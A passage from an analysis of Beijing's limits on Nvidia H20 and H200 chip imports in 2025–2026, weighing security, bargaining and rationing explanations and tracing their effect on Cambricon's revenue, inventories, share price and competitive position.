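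The terms of the H200 licences gave Chinese officials further grounds for suspicion, whether or not they believed the chips contained a kill switch. An American laboratory had to check each shipment, and Nvidia had to tell the US government about security at the buyer's sites and about the buyer's remote users in China.

A policy based on security should be strictest for sensitive users and apply to Nvidia's products generally. The August 2025 notices partly fit this description, since they were strictest on government and national security work. The 2026 approvals fit less well, because Beijing allowed H200s for some of its most important AI developers and asked them to explain why a Chinese chip would not do, which is a question about performance and supply. Security could be a reason to keep foreign chips out of inference, since a shutdown there would interrupt services for the public,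 while in training it would only delay a model. Even so, security explains the rules for state bodies better than it explains the distinctions Beijing drew between commercial uses.

### Bargaining with Washington

Chen put more weight on politics. He saw the summons as a signal to a domestic audience, and as a way for China to present itself as an "assertive buyer" that could walk away from a deal. The summons came days after trade talks in Stockholm and soon after the AI Action Plan. Informal guidance suits this purpose because officials can change it overnight. One of Reuters' sources said in January 2026 that the near-ban might change "should things evolve".

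Chen also expected H20 sales to remain strong, with Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek all buying, but Nvidia then sold very few H20s. The summons therefore led to something more lasting than the warning he described, though his explanation of its timing could still be right.

If Beijing was bargaining, it should have relaxed its limits when Washington made concessions. The Commerce Department licensed both chips and, according to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, added no Chinese company to its export control list between October 2025 and July 2026. Meeks accused Trump of turning export controls into "a bargaining chip" with China. Beijing still blocked the H200 for months after Trump offered it. The easing in July could have been a delayed response to these concessions, but The Information's sources attributed it to soaring demand for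 computing power.

Chinese officials have not publicly said what they want in exchange for letting the chips in. The commerce ministry denied in 2025 that Washington had released the H20 at China's request, which implied that China owed nothing in return. When the H200 approvals became known in July 2026, Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, said that China's position had been consistent and that it opposed the "weaponisation" of technology and trade. Bargaining is hard to rule out as an explanation, because almost any change in policy can be read as a tactic. It explains the timing of particular announcements, such as the antitrust finding during the Madrid talks, more convincingly than it explains more than a year of restrictions.

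### Rationing

Analysts interviewed in *Game-changer?* (Feng 2026) described the July approvals as a "middle-ground solution" that would ease a bottleneck in training while Chinese chipmakers developed better products. Shi Shenchang, an export-control lawyer at the Co-Effort Law Firm in Shanghai, thought Beijing might allow H200 imports because domestic chips were unlikely to close the country's computing gap in the near term. According to this explanation, officials let in foreign chips only for work that Chinese chips cannot yet do well.

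Rationing accounts for several details that the other explanations don't. Even in January, when the restrictions were tightest, officials were discussing exemptions for research. In July they approved the H200 for training, where its speed matters most, and steered inference towards Chinese chips. Rationing also helps explain why they were more flexible over the H200 than over the H20, which is too slow to be much use for training. Officials had reportedly decided by September 2025 that domestic chips matched the models Nvidia was allowed to sell, and that belief would have shaped the policy even if it was wrong.

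If officials had cared only about the shortage of AI chips, they would have let in many more H200s. A report by the Dadao Times Think Tank, cited by Zhang, estimates that in the first half of 2026 China accounted for 20 to 30% of world demand for AI chips but only 6% of supply. If China used everything it made, domestic chips met 20 to 30% of its needs. By the report's estimate of the market, the remaining demand was worth roughly $29 billion to $50 billion over those six months, while 200,000 H200s would cost about $5.4 billion.

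The small quotas make more sense if Beijing mainly wants to replace imported chips with Chinese ones and uses rationing to limit the damage. Rationing keeps most demand for Chinese chipmakers while allowing exceptions where AI developers would suffer too much. The American rule on overseas data centres will test this explanation, because companies that lose rented Nvidia chips will need more computing power in China. Beijing could supply some of it quickly by releasing H200s from Hong Kong. If it leaves them there while Chinese developers lack computing power, it is putting its chipmakers first even where their products are inadequate.

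## What happened to Cambricon's sales, 2025 to 2026

Cambricon's revenue fell slightly in the quarter when Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia and told firms to stop ordering the H20. Revenue had grown fastest earlier, between late 2024 and June 2025, and didn't grow quickly again until early 2026.

| Quarter | Revenue (million yuan) | Change on previous quarter | Net profit (million yuan) | Policy decisions |
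|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct–Dec 2024 | 989 | +721% | 272 | |
| Jan–Mar 2025 | 1,111 | +12% | 355 | |
| Apr–Jun 2025 | 1,769 | +59% | 683 | US licence requirement for the H20 (9 April) |
| Jul–Sep 2025 | 1,727 | −2% | 567 | US reopens H20 sales (July); CAC summons (31 July); notices and order freeze (August); RTX Pro 6000D order (September) |
| Oct–Dec 2025 | 1,890 | +9% | 455 | Chinese customs checks; reported ban on foreign chips in state-funded data centres (November) |
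| Jan–Mar 2026 | 2,885 | +53% | 1,013 | US opens H200 licensing; Beijing's near-ban on the H200 (January) |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | 3,111 | +8% | 1,298 | Near-ban continues |
| Jul–Sep 2026 | 3,531 | +14% | 1,404 | Beijing admits small numbers of H200s |

The 2025 figures come from Cambricon's annual report, *2025年年度报告* (2026). The row for late 2024 is that year's total minus the figure for its first nine months, which appears for comparison in the company's *2025 年第三季度报告* (2025). The figure for the first quarter of 2026 comes from a broker's note, *26Q1 利润增长提速，高景气需求驱动业绩释放* (2026), and those for the other two quarters come from Zheng (2026), *寒武纪前三季度营收净利润双双翻倍，营收95亿元、存货116亿元*.

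### The 4,348% rise

On 26 August 2025 Cambricon reported revenue of 2.88 billion yuan (about $400 million) for the first half of the year, up 4,348% on a year earlier, according to TechNode (2025). Cambricon made these sales before the summons, but it reported them five days after the Financial Times reported the freeze on H20 orders, so it was easy to link the two by mistake.

The percentage is also high largely because Cambricon's earlier sales were so low, at only about 65 million yuan in the first half of 2024. Compared with the second half of 2024, revenue grew 2.6-fold, which is still very fast. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein Research, said the company had gone from "tiny to small" (Paoli, 2025, *Nvidia's China-based rival posts 4,300% revenue jump*).

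In October, Cambricon reported revenue of 4.607 billion yuan for the first nine months of 2025. Subtracting first-half revenue leaves 1.727 billion yuan for July to September, 2.4% less than in the previous three months. Cambricon still reported year-on-year growth of 1,333% for the quarter, because its revenue in the same quarter of 2024 was only 121 million yuan.

### Why sales follow demand slowly

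Beijing's campaign could have raised demand for Cambricon's chips even though sales were flat between July and September 2025. A foundry takes months to turn an order into finished wafers, and other contractors must then package and test the chips before Cambricon can deliver them. In the first nine months of 2024, Cambricon paid 1.89 billion yuan for goods and services while its revenue was only 185 million, and those purchases probably supplied much of what it sold that winter. Likewise, most of the chips it sold between July and September 2025 must have been in production before the CAC summoned Nvidia.

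Cambricon also cannot expand production freely. One supplier, which it does not name, accounted for 55% of its purchases in 2025. SMIC, probably Cambricon's main foundry, was using 95.8% of its capacity in the third quarter of 2025, according to Wallstreetcn's summary of SMIC's results (2025). That figure covers all of SMIC's factories, including those for much simpler chips, so it is only indirect evidence about the advanced production lines Cambricon needs. Higher yields, however, would raise output without new equipment. Cambricon's accelerators need fast memory, and Washington has restricted exports of the most advanced kind to China since December 2024.

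Production figures in Cambricon's annual report suggest that supply was limited. The company made 127,673 chips and circuit boards in 2025, about five times as many as in 2024, and sold 117,436, or 92%. The same table lists 857,057 units in stock, but most of these must have been made before 2024, because Cambricon made only about 153,000 units in 2024 and 2025 combined. The stock probably consists largely of small, cheap chips for devices outside data centres, in which case it does not contradict a shortage.

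Cambricon's unit sales tripled in 2025, while its revenue rose 5.5-fold. Average revenue per unit therefore rose from roughly 30,000 to 55,000 yuan, probably because expensive data-centre products made up a larger share of sales. A price rise could have contributed, but the company's gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products) fell from about 57% to 55%.

### What the stock and the orders reveal

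Cambricon has been buying as if it expects far higher sales. Its inventories rose from 1.8 billion yuan at the end of 2024 to 4.9 billion a year later and 11.7 billion in September 2026. Li Jia (2026) noted in *AI芯片需求持续释放，寒武纪Q3营收同比增长104.47%，净利润增147.74%* that its prepayments to suppliers quadrupled to 3.0 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026.

Cambricon's gross margin was still near 55% in the first half of 2026, according to Levi Li (2026), in *Cambricon AI chip revenue doubles as China demand surges*. At that margin, the products it sold between July and September cost it about 1.6 billion yuan, so its inventories would last seven quarters at that rate of sales.

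Cambricon's inventory is weaker evidence of current demand than it looks, because the company attributed the 2025 increase mainly to raw materials, which it may be holding while it waits for other parts or for packaging. Cambricon also told investors that it stockpiles to guard against rising prices, and a company on the US Entity List has reason to buy early. It lists its inventory losing value as a risk, since newer chips could make the ones it holds hard to sell.

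Advance payments from customers would be better evidence, but they are small. By the end of March 2026, customers had paid Cambricon 396 million yuan in advance, up from almost nothing in December, and the broker took this as confirmation of strong demand. By September the balance had fallen to 141 million, about 4% of a quarter's revenue.

The largest reported order comes from ByteDance, which is Cambricon's biggest internet customer and has ordered about 200,000 chips in advance, according to Caixin Global. At Cambricon's average revenue per unit in 2025, those chips would be worth about 11 billion yuan, more than its total sales in the first nine months of 2026. Cambricon has not confirmed the order, and the small prepayments suggest that ByteDance has paid little or nothing upfront. ByteDance may therefore be able to reduce the order if it can get Nvidia chips instead.

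### The share price in August 2025

Cambricon's share price could change much faster than its sales, and it did. The shares were at about 584 yuan on 24 July 2025, almost the same as in late June, so Washington's decision to reopen the market to the H20 had done them little harm. By 27 August they had risen 135%, to 1,372.10 yuan (Xu, 2025, *Cambricon’s Shares Jump After Chinese AI Chip Firm Posts Record First-Half Profit*).

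The CAC's summons, the notices and the freeze on H20 orders all became public during those five weeks and probably drove part of the rally. Xu describes investors betting that Chinese chips would replace imports. But investors had plenty of other good news. Cambricon reported a record profit, Goldman Sachs raised its price target for the stock by half, and the government published new plans to spread the use of AI. Yeo and Li (2025) reported in *China AI chip leader Cambricon sees record earnings boost from DeepSeek* that DeepSeek said it had tailored its latest model to the next generation of Chinese chips.

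On 28 August, Cambricon warned investors that its share price might have moved away from the company's fundamentals, and forecast revenue of 5 billion to 7 billion yuan for 2025. First-half revenue was 2.9 billion, so the forecast implied 2.1 billion to 4.1 billion for the second half. The top of that range was only 43% above the first half, although management knew about the campaign against the H20 by then. Actual revenue for the year was 6.5 billion yuan.

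The rally did help Cambricon raise money. That autumn the company sold 3.3 million new shares at 1,195 yuan each, raising 4.0 billion yuan to develop chips and software for large AI models. At the July price, it would have had to issue about twice as many shares to raise the same amount.

The shares climbed further in 2026, and on 30 June Cambricon became the first company on Shanghai's Star Market to be worth more than 1 trillion yuan (Zheng 2026, *Cambricon Slides Even as Chinese AI Chipmaker's First-Half Earnings Double*). The shares then fell sharply as investors worried about an AI bubble (Ge 2026, *Chart of the Day*). On 27 October Cambricon was worth about 574 billion yuan, almost exactly what it had been worth on 27 August 2025, although its quarterly revenue had doubled. Investors had thus priced in much of the growth that followed Beijing's campaign before Cambricon made the sales.

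### Weighing the causes

Cambricon's sales surge began in the last quarter of 2024, when revenue rose eightfold, from 121 million to 989 million yuan. Neither DeepSeek's R1, the model that set off a rush to deploy AI in China, nor Washington's H20 licence requirement can have started the growth, because DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and Washington imposed the requirement that April.

Supply better explains the first jump in sales. TrendForce estimates that SMIC began mass-producing the Siyuan 590 in the third quarter of 2024. Chinese companies already could not legally import Nvidia's best chips, and Chinese officials were urging them to choose domestic chips over the H20. Beijing may therefore have contributed to the first jump, but through this earlier pressure rather than the 2025 campaign.

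The 59% rise in Cambricon's revenue between April and June 2025 coincided with the halt in H20 exports caused by the US licence requirement. Ray Wang of the research firm Futurum told Paoli that US controls had left "a big market void" for Chinese competitors. The void was far larger than Cambricon could fill. Nvidia expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 revenue between May and July, while Cambricon's quarterly revenue rose by only 658 million yuan, or roughly $90 million. The licence requirement probably helped Cambricon sell chips it had already ordered, but Cambricon could not get more made within a few weeks.

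DeepSeek's success increased demand for inference, which Chinese accelerators handle better than training. Cambricon adapted its software to run models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, which made its chips easier to adopt. In its annual report, the company attributes its growth to rising demand for AI computing and to its own products, and does not credit Beijing's import limits. This omission proves little, because a company has good reason to praise its products and avoid discussing informal government orders. Yeo and Li mention both the AI boom and official encouragement to use domestic technology.

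Without Beijing's guidance, Nvidia might have sold $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s between August and October 2025, by its own estimate. That is 8 to 20 times Cambricon's revenue of about $240 million for July to September. Even a small share of those buyers could have filled Cambricon's order book, so the guidance may have greatly increased its orders without raising its sales that quarter.

If the campaign increased Cambricon's sales, the effect should have appeared some months later. Revenue rose only 9% in the last quarter of 2025. Shipments to internet companies were stable that quarter, according to 华泰证券's *Inventory Levels on the Rise, Focus on New Product Iterations* (2026). Revenue then rose 53% in the first quarter of 2026, five to seven months after the August notices, which is a plausible delay for chips that Cambricon ordered in response. But an increase in SMIC's output or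 continued growth in AI spending would produce the same pattern. The near-ban on the H200 in January came too late to affect how many chips Cambricon had ready that quarter, though it may have kept some buyers from waiting for Nvidia.

Cambricon's gross margin stayed at 54 to 55% from the summer of 2025 into 2026. If the guidance had left buyers competing desperately for its chips, the company should have been able to charge more, and its margin would probably have risen. Cambricon may have held prices down to win long-term customers, or higher costs may have offset any price increases, but its accounts contain no sign of a windfall from the campaign.

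Cambricon's five biggest customers accounted for 89% of its revenue in 2025. Four of them were new that year and together spent 4.5 billion yuan, or 85% of the increase in revenue over 2024. Beijing could therefore have changed Cambricon's results by influencing only a few companies. The annual report does not name these customers or say when they placed their orders. The largest accounted for 26% of revenue, so ByteDance alone cannot explain the increase unless it also bought through server makers.

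Other Chinese chip designers also grew quickly. Moore Threads, which makes graphics processors, increased its revenue by 147% in the first half of 2026, to 1.74 billion yuan, according to Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026), while Cambricon's rose 108%. MetaX, another rival, grew by 75% in the first quarter, according to Yicai's *Cambricon's Stock Soars to Record High* (2026). Cambricon's success in 2026 was therefore not just the result of a better chip or one lucky contract. US controls, Beijing's guidance and the AI boom affected all these companies, so comparing their growth doesn't show how much each factor contributed.

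### Competition and the 100 billion yuan target

Market-share estimates give a rough idea of how much Chinese chipmakers gained from Nvidia's retreat. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reported that TrendForce expected foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market to fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026, and the share of domestic chip suppliers, led by Huawei and Cambricon, to rise from 46% to 56%. If the market stayed the same size, that gain would increase domestic suppliers' sales by 22%. Cambricon's revenue rose 107% in the first nine months of 2026, so most of its growth must have come from a larger market or from gains against other Chinese suppliers.

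This calculation understates the effect of the import limits because it starts from 2025, when both governments were already restricting Nvidia's sales. Chinese companies had ordered two million H200s, so without Beijing's limits, foreign suppliers might well have gained market share in 2026.

The remaining 23% of the market belongs to chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves, up from 20% in 2025. Caixin Global reported that Alibaba and Baidu were moving towards separate stock market listings for their chip units, T-Head and Kunlunxin, which would give the units more money to compete with Cambricon. Internet companies that design their own chips need to buy fewer from others, and they also add to the competition for manufacturing capacity. Industry executives told Caixin that this capacity was persistently short and that low yields made the shortage worse.

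Cambricon nevertheless expects to grow much larger. After reporting record revenue of 3.53 billion yuan for the third quarter of 2026, it told investors that it was targeting at least 100 billion yuan in total revenue for 2026 to 2028, according to Yicai's *Cambricon Announces Record Third-Quarter Results Amid AI Boom* (2026). The company uses this target to judge performance. In July it had proposed an incentive plan, *2026年限制性股票激励计划（草案）摘要公告* (2026), that would initially offer shares at 750 yuan each to 945 people, about 85% of its workforce.

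Cambricon earned 9.5 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026. To reach the target, it must average about 10 billion a quarter until the end of 2028, nearly three times its record quarter. Turning its entire inventory into products and selling them at the current margin would earn about 26 billion yuan, less than a third of what it still needs. The rest would have to come from chips for which it has not yet secured materials and manufacturing capacity.
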